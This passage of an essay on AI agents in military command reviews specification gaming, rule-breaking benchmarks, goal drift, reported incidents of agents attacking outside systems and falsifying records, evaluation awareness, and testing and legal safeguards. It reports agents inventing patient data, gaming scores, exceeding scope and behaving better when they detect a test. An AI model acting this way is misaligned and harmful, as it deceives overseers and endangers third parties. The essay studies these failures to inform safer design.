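The best-known story of this kind describes a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a London conference in May 2023. In the story, a drone earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but its operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

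After the story had spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken. It was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. It is therefore an argument, with roughly these premises:

1. The drone earns points for destroying sites and none for obedience.
2. The operator's veto costs it points.
3. If no veto arrives, the drone may fire.
4. The drone can work out where vetoes come from.
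5. It is able to attack the operator or the tower, and no constraint forbids this.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose there are ten sites and the operator vetoes three strikes. An obedient drone earns 7 points, and one that silences the operator earns 10. A penalty of more than 3 points for killing the operator makes that plan score lower than obeying, but the drone can still earn 10 by attacking the tower, so trainers who add only that penalty make the same mistake as the officer who forgot about the mist.

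Hamilton's drone has a reason to attack its operator only if the operator is on the loop, meaning that the drone can strike unless the operator stops it. If every strike needed the operator's approval, killing the operator would leave the drone unable to earn points. Even then, the drone could still gain by making a doubtful target look more convincing.

The premises about what the drone knows and can attack probably don't hold for existing weapons. A drone that learns from reward would learn to attack its operator only if the simulator allowed it, the drone did it during training, and its score then improved. Simulator designers have little reason to allow this. An AI agent could reach the same plan by reasoning, without having tried it. But the reports from Ukraine describe drones that recognise an object and dive at it, which is much simpler than planning against an operator.

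One possible fix is to give the drone a point for each strike the operator vetoes. It then earns 10 points whether or not it silences the operator. But holding fire is much easier than getting past missiles, so the drone would benefit from proposing targets the operator is sure to refuse.

The story shows how a machine could better meet its objective by defeating its own supervision. Only experiments and incidents can provide evidence of how often real machines would do so.

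### Breaking a rule to reach a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents under pressure to produce results. In each of its 40 scenarios, the agent's standing instructions set ethical, legal or safety rules, and its task set a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a medical trial. The database held 55 patients, but only 30 qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 decided that these results were probably typing errors and replaced them with invented ones.

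The researchers have since updated the benchmark, which now covers twelve models, most of them from 2026. Nine of the twelve knowingly broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so most often, in 62.8% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.7 never did so in its 80 runs, but with only 40 scenarios, its true failure rate could still be almost 9%.

Each scenario was worded in two ways, one demanding the result and the other mentioning that it would be desirable. In 50 cases a model broke the rules only when the prompt demanded the result, but in 30 cases it did so only under the gentler wording. Softening an order therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from breaking the rules.

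Ignorance does not explain most of the violations. When the researchers asked Grok to judge its own conduct afterwards, it rated 46 of its 49 bad runs as unethical. (Language models also did the main scoring, and no person checked it.)

Newer models were not reliably safer. Violations fell in five of the nine model families and rose in four, but most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The clear exceptions were Grok and GPT. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. But the newer Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models committed clearly less serious violations than their predecessors.

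Where a rule is stated also affects how often agents break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve openly available models on 97 office tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a rule, with nobody available to grant an exception. In some runs the user stated the rule in the instruction, and in others the agent had to read it in an internal document. The researchers also varied the pressure to finish by telling the agent to see the job through and sending automatic reminders when it stopped. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule.

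| | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke a rule found in a document, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In a sample that another model examined, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their excuse.

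An armed force often states the task in an order and keeps its standing limits in a separate document, such as its rules of engagement. The results of Lee and colleagues are a good reason to repeat the most important limits in the order itself. Under pressure to finish, the model gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the rules in documents but 15.5% of those the user stated. The choice of model mattered even more, since GLM 5.3 broke only 1% of the rules in documents.

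### When the objective itself drifts

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift* and measured it with a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Then they sent it news stories and messages from unhappy colleagues that favoured the opposite goal, without anyone ordering it to change.

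The drift score compares two shares of the agent's budget:

drift = φ₀ − φ₁

Here φ₀ is the share the agent puts into suitable companies when nobody pressures it, and φ₁ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted from their goal. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their instructions only stated the goal of maximising profit, and drifted much less when the instructions added that this was their "one and only goal". The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

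In another test the agent had to pursue a temporary sub-goal before returning to its real objective. The longer it spent on the sub-goal, the more it drifted from that objective. A military agent with this weakness might suppress air defences so that a convoy could pass, then keep attacking them after the convoy had arrived.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones did much better. When *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on them, almost all held to their goal through 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from an older agent that had already drifted, many continued its mistakes. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The effect varied a good deal between the investment fund and a simulated hospital emergency room.

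Inherited drift could matter to a headquarters where one agent takes over another's log at the end of a shift. The new agent might have passed every test that began with a clean record. But Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that never drifts may also be hard to correct. Some of the messages Arike and colleagues sent would have given a human fund manager good reason to ask the owners whether they still wanted the same thing.

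### Agents that left their tests in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 involved more than invented patients and imaginary stocks. In the larger one, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and for many tasks that way was impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a means of communicating. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

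Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. The agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and some tried to falsify the records of their actions.

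This is large-scale specification gaming. The agents pursued the score, although OpenAI wanted to know what they could do using permitted methods.

The investigation had limits. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though some of the attackers had run on the same model. OpenAI did give them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but most of these seem to be missing a little of the agents' activity.

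The other incident happened during a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model took hostile action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) found that the model did no real-world harm but treated the incident as serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

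Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

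Newer models did better in this test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to the technology site XenoSpectrum (2026). The cause may be better training, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. If they behave well because they recognise the test, the improvement could disappear in real use.

Models are not becoming steadily safer either. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In a separate analysis of cheating in hacking tests, AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change how they train a model.

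### Do these results apply to armed forces?

None of these agents controlled a weapon, and most of the tests were set in imaginary offices or hacking exercises. The researchers built situations where the goal conflicted with the rules, so a violation rate of 40% in a test doesn't mean an agent would break 40% of its rules in ordinary work. Li and colleagues warn against reading their figures as estimates of real incidents. A military system may also have stronger technical limits and a trained crew.

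Measurable goals, pressure to finish and absent supervisors are all common in war. An officer may judge a targeting agent by the number of launchers it finds, and jamming may cut the agent off from everyone who could grant an exception.

An agent that behaves well in an office may not behave well in a command post, because even a small change in the task can make a large difference. Li and colleagues tested models in two scenarios that involved nearly the same statistical work. The models falsified data or otherwise broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they were preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when they were applying to renew a government grant.

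A model that wrongly believes its targets are simulated can still harm real ones, although its actions do not show what it would do to people it knew were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

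Such cases are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, though most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to behave this way. But armed forces run many exercises, and a system that mistakes a real operation for one could do great damage. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model treats the situation as a simulation.

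### An objective with explicit weights

One remedy is to write a fuller objective and make the right people responsible for it. Elands, Huizing and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose an explicit *goal function*, a formula that gives every aim a weight. Legislators would set the ethical and legal part. The government and military authorities would add the strategic goals and rules of engagement for each operation, and the commander would add the aims of the mission. The machine would use the formula to look for the best plan, but could never change the formula itself.

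For the river, the machine might minimise

L = w₁M + w₂D + w₃F

where F is the number of false alarms and the three weights are human decisions. Somebody would have to declare how many frightened families are worth one missed crossing. Politicians may dislike putting that in writing, but otherwise a programmer may settle it by accident. If the government published the ethical part, outsiders could also inspect it.

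The authorities would also have to decide how the machine handles risk. Suppose one plan misses 4 crossings every night, while another misses none on nine nights out of ten and 20 on the tenth. The second plan is better on average, with 2 misses a night, but its worst night is five times as bad. A machine that minimises average misses would choose the second plan, while one that minimises misses on the worst night would choose the first, even with identical weights.

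Even carefully chosen weights apply only to the aims in the formula. If nobody lists deterred crossings, the formula has no w₂ and the drones fly low. The more useful part of the proposal may be that the machine explains its plan before carrying it out and answers questions about hypothetical situations. An officer who reads "fly low over the crossing all night" in the plan can see the problem immediately.

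That check could be weaker than it looks. Elands and colleagues would also hold anyone who overrides the machine accountable for disregarding the limits set by higher authorities, so an officer who notices a loophole might hesitate to intervene. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that their claims for the framework still need validation.

### Limits and permission to fail

A hard constraint prevents the machine from breaking a limit to raise its score. Elands and colleagues suggest combining their formula with such "red lines", even if the machine then sometimes chooses a less effective plan. At the river, a minimum height of 100 metres would rule out skimming the water.

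A machine that optimises a score will often go right up to such a limit, though. Suppose drones at exactly 100 metres frighten away 10 groups and miss 2 of the other 30. That plan scores 2 under the original objective, which is still better than the distant watch. A penalty of 0.3 for each deterred crossing raises its score to 5, which makes the distant watch the better plan. The limit and the penalty work better together than either does alone.

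Stating the limit in the instructions is also not enough, since the agents that Lee and colleagues tested still broke some of the rules the user stated. Separate software can enforce a minimum height, as it enforced the boundary in the simulated drone flights, but it cannot enforce a rule such as "do not intimidate civilians".

Strict limits can make the objective impossible, so the machine needs an acceptable way to fail. In the incident at OpenAI, impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. An order could add "if you cannot watch the crossing within these limits, keep the best view you can and report the gap". That sentence is easy to add, but it will do little good if the officer's superiors treat every reported gap as a failure.

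### Asking when unsure

The agent could also ask the officer before it uses an unusual method. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that the officer would object. An objectionable plan does harm h, and asking costs c in lost time. If the agent can fall back on a harmless plan after an objection, it should ask whenever

qh > c

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay from asking, the agent should ask when it estimates more than a 5% chance of an objection.

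This works only if the agent's estimate of q is reasonable. An agent that puts q at 1% will fly low without asking, and its mistake will harm the people who were crossing. Mythos 5 was often wrongly confident that its targets were simulated. When the office agents broke a rule, they had often written it down beforehand, so uncertainty was not their main problem. In the earlier tests of incomplete instructions, the agents seldom asked questions.

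People can list the occasions on which the agent must ask first, so that asking doesn't depend on how confident it is. The list could include any action that the agent cannot undo or that affects people outside the mission, such as flying low over a civilian crossing. If the list is too long, the officer will start approving requests without reading them. The agent will also get no answer when the enemy is jamming the radio, so the order has to name a default. At the river, the drones could keep watching from a distance, though they would miss about four crossings a night.

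## Testing a system that chooses its own methods

An officer who orders the drones to watch from a distance if the radio fails needs some reason to believe they will do it. If the drones follow a script, testers can provide that reason with fairly little work, because they know which rule each situation will trigger.

Suppose one of a drone's rules is "if the battery is below 20%, go home". Testers divide the readings into two classes, below 20% and 20% or above, and try one reading from each. They also try readings at the boundary, such as 19% and 20%, because programmers often confuse "below" with "at or below". Each time, they compare what the drone does with what the specification requires. A successful test at 12% is also good evidence about 11% and 13%, since the same line of code handles all three.

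Testing combinations of conditions takes more work. If the battery, wind, radio link and visibility each have three levels, there are 81 combinations. But nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from any two conditions, which is enough to catch a fault that appears whenever the wind is high and the radio is down. They may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

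All of this depends on people thinking of the right classes. Testers who never thought of fog would have approved the river script. But once the programmers have written a rule for fog, the testers can add a class for it and rerun the old tests to check that nothing else has changed.

### Two reassignments that look alike

Two actions by an AI agent can seem to belong in the same class but have very different consequences. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that allocates an army's units to tasks and makes two proposals. The first would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second would reassign the screening unit, which watches for the enemy and gives the main force early warning, an hour before the main force goes into action. This would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

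A tester who sorts actions by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and check only one. If the tester happens to pick the maintenance unit, the agent passes.

The tester could add a class for reassignments that expose the main force, but there may be many other dangerous kinds that nobody has thought of. If each of 40 units can move to any of nine other tasks at any of 24 hours, there are 8,640 possible reassignments. Two reassignments that are harmless separately may leave a gap together, and there are more than 37 million possible pairs.

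Testers also have to judge the whole sequence of actions, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way, or a bad result through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI paused its internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that developers must ask what outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. Reassigning a screening unit, for example, is an ordinary order, and only someone who knows when the attack begins can see the mistake.

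### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents about testing AI and autonomous systems, most of them American, British or from NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and worked out which assumptions about the system each one depends on. They identified eight assumptions in total and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
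|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can define | The agent composes new actions, and similar requests can lead to different ones |
| Testers know the inputs | The agent decides which sources to consult during the mission |
| The connected equipment stays the same | The agent may gain tools, databases or other agents after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
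| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and its goal may drift |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | Agents exchange messages whose content nobody specified |
| A person can understand the system and stop it | The agent's behaviour is harder to predict, and there is more of it to watch |

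Even a simple comparison is harder when the agent chooses its own inputs. Suppose testers want to know whether rain affects an agent that tracks ships. The agent uses an aircraft's radar in dry weather but switches to a submarine's sonar in rain. If its results get worse, the testers can't tell whether the rain itself or the switch to sonar caused the change. An agent may also obey instructions that an enemy has planted in a document it reads. Checking that the document has the right format would not prevent this.

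Memory can also make test results invalid, but more slowly. In another of the imagined cases, the same ship-tracking agent works through several changes of watch. It gives each new officer a mix of observations and earlier inferences, without a way to tell them apart. After a week, the agent may be treating a guess from Monday as if radar had confirmed it. The software is the same version that passed its tests, so no rule requires new tests. Wiping the memory every evening would keep the test results valid, but it would also remove the ability to remember, which the navy wanted.

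An army can therefore complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way in the field. In June 2026, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network, its project for managing battles with AI agents. It could satisfy the wording of that promise using methods designed for a different kind of system.

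The review relies on public documents, which leave out much of what experienced testers do, and secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues compared the properties of agents with descriptions of testing methods and inferred where the two conflict. They ran no experiments, so they can't say how often a test would mislead anyone. There is independent evidence for some of the eight problems. In the simulated drone missions described earlier, for example, the same model often succeeded in one run and failed in another from an identical start.

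### What 300 clean runs prove

Testers who can't list an agent's behaviour can still run it many times and count the failures. If each trial has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but a system that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. One failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

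To support a claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At one run a night, that would take 82 years. A simulator could complete them far sooner, but the result would be of little use if the simulator left out whatever causes the failures.

The same arithmetic applies to scripts, but testers can also read a script, and a dozen tests may be enough for a rule they understand completely. With an agent, testers have to rely almost entirely on the number of clean runs, so it matters more when the formula's conditions don't hold.

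The bound covers only the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose 5% of nights at the river are foggy, so 300 randomly chosen nights include about 15 with fog. If the drones never fail in these trials, the bound for all nights is 1%, but the bound for foggy nights is 18%. An enemy who notices that the drones struggle in fog will wait for a foggy night to cross, so the 18% bound matters more than it would if crossings fell on foggy nights only by chance.

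The trials may also be less independent than they look. Testers might reach 300 by running 30 situations ten times each. If each situation has m runs, and r is the correlation between the results of those runs, the 300 runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Anyone who reports 300 clean runs should therefore report how many different situations they covered.

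Test results for an agent with a memory can go out of date as its memory changes. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failure on its first night, and the chance rises by 0.1 percentage points every night as bad inferences build up. If testers always start it with an empty memory, they have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 nights. If they see none, they would correctly report an upper bound of 1% on a new agent's failure rate. By its thirtieth night in use, the agent's failure rate would be 3%.

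Long missions have a similar effect. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it will make one in about 2% of 20-step tests. In a 1,000-step operation, the chance of making one is 63%. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length of real tasks as well as their content. It also turned its own incidents into new tests, and found that models behaved more safely in real use when they had improved on these tests.

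Finally, the formula holds only if testers recognise every failure. If they approve the proposal to move the screening unit, that run counts as clean. If they notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 2% after 300 runs.

Nobody can read thousands of long records, so testers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues warn that these judges need testing too. They cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who increased judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% by altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged. Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

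### When the agent recognises the test

More runs may not help if the agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of tests and never misbehaves in those. If its real failure rate is p, the testers will measure

(1 − r)p

An agent that recognises 96% of tests and fails 5% of the time in real use would fail only 0.2% of its tests. Testers would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs. If they saw none, they would report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, when the rate in real use is five times that.

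The 96% figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model may consider this possibility without being sure of it or changing its behaviour, so the example is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

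There is good evidence that some models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

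*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger comparison at OpenAI, points the other way. It examined how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

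The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it hinted at the test's purpose as well as at the fact that it was a test. The models and tasks were also different. The practical problem for an armed force is that a test can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the 3/n bound does not correct for either error.

Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real, such as a familiar training area or an enemy that never hits anyone. One way to remove them is to use real material. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how people will use the new one. An army could similarly give a planning agent the reports from last month's operations.

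Replaying recorded operations works well for testing an agent's first decision but less well for later ones. If the agent sends a drone to post E but the real drone stayed at post A, there is no recording of what the camera at E would have seen. The testers have to invent the pictures, and the agent may be able to tell from them that it is being tested. An army also has far fewer operations to replay than a chatbot company has conversations.

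Once an agent is in service, a monitor, usually a second AI that reads the agent's actions and reasoning, can catch some of what the tests miss. But the AI Security Institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A commander should therefore be wary of approving an agent after limited testing because a monitor is expected to catch any mistakes.

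### Teams of agents

Testing is harder still because an army would probably use several agents together. In one of Richard and colleagues' cases, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan has the brigade east of the river on Tuesday, while the strike plan has it west of the river until Wednesday. Testers who examined the three agents separately would find nothing wrong. Staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

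Combining systems can also defeat their safeguards, making the group much less safe than any of its members. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using them together. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often unsafe outputs would occur in an ordinary headquarters.

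Having agents check each other helps less if they all run on the same model. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. If the checkers tend to miss the same errors, that figure could be close to 10%. Armed forces could buy models from different suppliers to reduce this risk, though they would then have more systems to test.

It may be hard to establish whether teamwork improves the results at all. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents and found that in seven, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. When a new agent joins a team, testing it alone is not enough, because it may change how the others behave. A team of ten has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so retesting every combination after each change soon becomes impractical.

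### The Patriot shootdowns

A defender of AI agents could reply that scripts fail too, sometimes fatally. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The Patriot's software had classified the returning aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and the soldiers had only seconds to decide.

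Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. As Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The soldiers readied the launchers but did not order them to fire, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

In both cases, the Patriot followed rules written by people who had not allowed for the situation, rather than inventing its own method. The reply is therefore right that a scripted weapon can pass its tests and still kill the people it was supposed to protect.

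But a script's mistake is generally easier to correct than an agent's. Investigators can trace it to a particular rule, reproduce it with the same inputs and fix the rule in every battery that uses it. This can take time, and the second crew's problem was different from the first crew's. An agent might not repeat its mistake under identical conditions. Developers who retrain it to remove the fault may also change its behaviour elsewhere, which would make their old test results less useful.

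A script also has fewer ways to fail. The Patriot could fire at the wrong object or fail to fire at the right one. An agent that can move units, send messages and start other agents has many more options, some of which its testers will not have considered.

However, an agent might have avoided the first shootdown. It could have detected that the supposed missile was flying where friendly aircraft were due to return, even if nobody had written a rule about it. So an agent could be the better choice if it fails less often than the script and its worst failures are no worse. If it fails half as often but does five times as much harm each time, it will do two and a half times as much harm on average.

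### Narrower promises

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe to use in a headquarters". Testers may be able to support narrower claims if testing methods improve. Each of these narrower claims reduces the agent's freedom to choose its method, some much more than others.

A *mission envelope* is the declared range of tasks, places, times and conditions in which a system may operate. For the river job, it might cover unarmed observation along five kilometres of river, for up to twelve hours, in winds below 40 kilometres an hour. Testers can then sample nights within those limits, so they know which conditions the 3/n bound covers.

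The idea of an envelope comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy can push the drones outside their limits, for example by jamming them. The envelope also rules out some good methods. If it excludes fog, the drones will leave on foggy nights, when choosing their own posts would have helped most. Testers could include fog, but they would then have to test on many more foggy nights.

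*Runtime constraints* are rules that separate software enforces during the mission, as it enforced the boundary in the simulated drone flights. For the army in the earlier example, one rule might be that the main force must have a screening unit throughout the two hours before an attack. The software would work out where the units would be after a proposed move, and block the move if it would leave the main force without a screen. It wouldn't need a list of the thousands of possible reassignments.

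Because people write these rules, testers can examine the checking software as they would any other script. The rules limit the agent's freedom only a little, since it can still use any method they don't forbid, but they will sometimes exclude a good one. For example, a commander might accept ten minutes without a screen to replace a tired unit with a fresh one, which the rule would not allow.

Because an agent's behaviour varies, some designs guarantee only that it will obey a rule with a stated probability. This is much weaker than blocking a command that would break the rule. If an agent has a 99% chance of obeying the rule at each action, independent of its other actions, its chance of obeying throughout 50 actions is only about 61%.

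People can also write the mission itself in a restricted language that a computer can check. The mission consists of tasks that the vehicle has already shown it can do, such as "search this area" or "meet the other boat". Each task either succeeds, fails or runs into a constraint, and the person writing the mission has to say what the vehicle does next in each case. A mission of ten tasks has 30 branches, which an officer can read in a few minutes.

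Before launch, software can confirm that no branch of the plan is missing and that every task that might cause harm includes the necessary permissions. The vehicle then follows the same text that the officer approved, so translation can't introduce errors. But the check can't establish that the mission is wise, and a complete plan to fly low over the river all night could pass.

Of these measures, this one restricts the machine's freedom the most. The machine still chooses how to search an area, but people have chosen the tasks and their order, so the mission is close to a script. An agent could recover some of that freedom by drafting the mission in the restricted language, with the software and an officer both checking the draft before launch. It would then have to stop and submit a new draft before doing anything its approved branches did not cover.

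Staged fielding gradually gives the agent more freedom. At the river, it could spend its first month recommending moves while an officer gives the orders. It could then move the drones itself on quiet nights, and later every night. If it operated at ten rivers, a month would provide 300 nights of evidence from real conditions. The main drawback is delay, but the early stages also don't show how the agent behaves without an officer to catch its mistakes.

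Once the agent is in service, the army can keep a frozen copy of the version it approved, give the copy a sample of the working agent's inputs, and compare their decisions. Suppose two identical copies normally agree 90% of the time because of ordinary variation. If the copy and the working agent agree on 88 decisions out of 100, there is little reason for concern. If they agree on only 60, the agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour, and someone should check whether the change is an improvement.

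The approval can also expire, perhaps after 90 days, or earlier if the agent gets a new model, tool or teammate. Richard and colleagues would also make a named owner responsible for the uncertainty that remains. Under an expiry rule, the agent can't use a promising new tool until testers have examined the agent and tool together, and its old methods may be out of date by then. If each renewal also wipes the agent's memory, it loses what it has learned about the river.

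Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should end an approval. A threshold that is too low will ground the drones after every unusual night, while one that is too high could let bad behaviour continue for most of the 90 days.

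## Human judgement, law and responsibility for the chosen method

If an approved agent plans an attack that kills civilians, its test results won't determine who was responsible for choosing that method. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The means are the weapons, and the methods are the ways of using them, such as the hour and direction of an attack.

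More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not, but lawyers generally regard the duty to take precautions as customary law, which also applies to states outside the treaty.

### Who chooses how to attack?

Suppose an officer wants to close a bridge before an enemy column reaches it the next morning. The officer gives a planning agent that objective and one constraint, a limit of five expected civilian deaths. The agent finds three plans.

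| Plan | Chance of closing the bridge | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the bridge in the evening | 95% | 4 |
| Bomb the bridge at 3 a.m. | 94% | 0.2 |
| Crater the approach road at 3 a.m. | 85% | 0 |

The agent picks the evening attack because it has the best chance of success and stays within the limit. Article 57 would require a human planner who knew about all three plans to wait until 3 a.m. unless there was a good military reason not to, and a one-percentage-point better chance of success is hardly a good reason.

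The officer's limit was an attempt to apply *proportionality*, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A numerical limit can roughly express that rule, because the rule applies to one plan at a time. The duty to take precautions requires comparing plans, so a plan can satisfy every limit and still be unlawful.

Approving the objective and limits in advance is therefore not enough, but it might be if the officer also told the agent how to compare plans ("among plans within two percentage points of the best, choose the one with the fewest expected civilian deaths"). The agent would then choose the 3 a.m. bombing. It would still pick the hour, but a person would have decided how much military advantage to give up for the safety of civilians. The officer would also need good reason to trust the agent's estimates.

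Having an officer approve the finished plan doesn't solve the problem if the agent presents only the evening attack. The officer can see that four deaths are fewer than five, but not that a much safer plan exists. The agent would also need to show the plans it rejected.

Agents could also help militaries attack more carefully. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, and a staff whose software can compare a thousand plans in a minute has less excuse for missing the safest one.

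Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads Article 57 more strictly, as requiring people to fully predict and explain a system's choices beforehand, and argues that they can't do this with machine learning. Article 57 is less demanding than that, since it refers to feasible precautions, and commanders can't fully predict what a platoon will do either. The same essay argues more convincingly that the law treats each attack as the result of a single decision. An attack by a swarm may result from many sensors and machines affecting each other, without any one moment at which somebody could have taken precautions.

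The duty continues after launch. People must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They can't do this if the enemy is jamming the radio, so either the weapon has to stop itself or the commander has to set limits beforehand that are tight enough to make stopping unlikely to be necessary.

The river drones only watch, so they don't attack anyone in the legal sense, which requires an act of violence. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. That duty still applies to an officer whose drones frighten families away from the crossing all night.

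### Telling fighters from civilians

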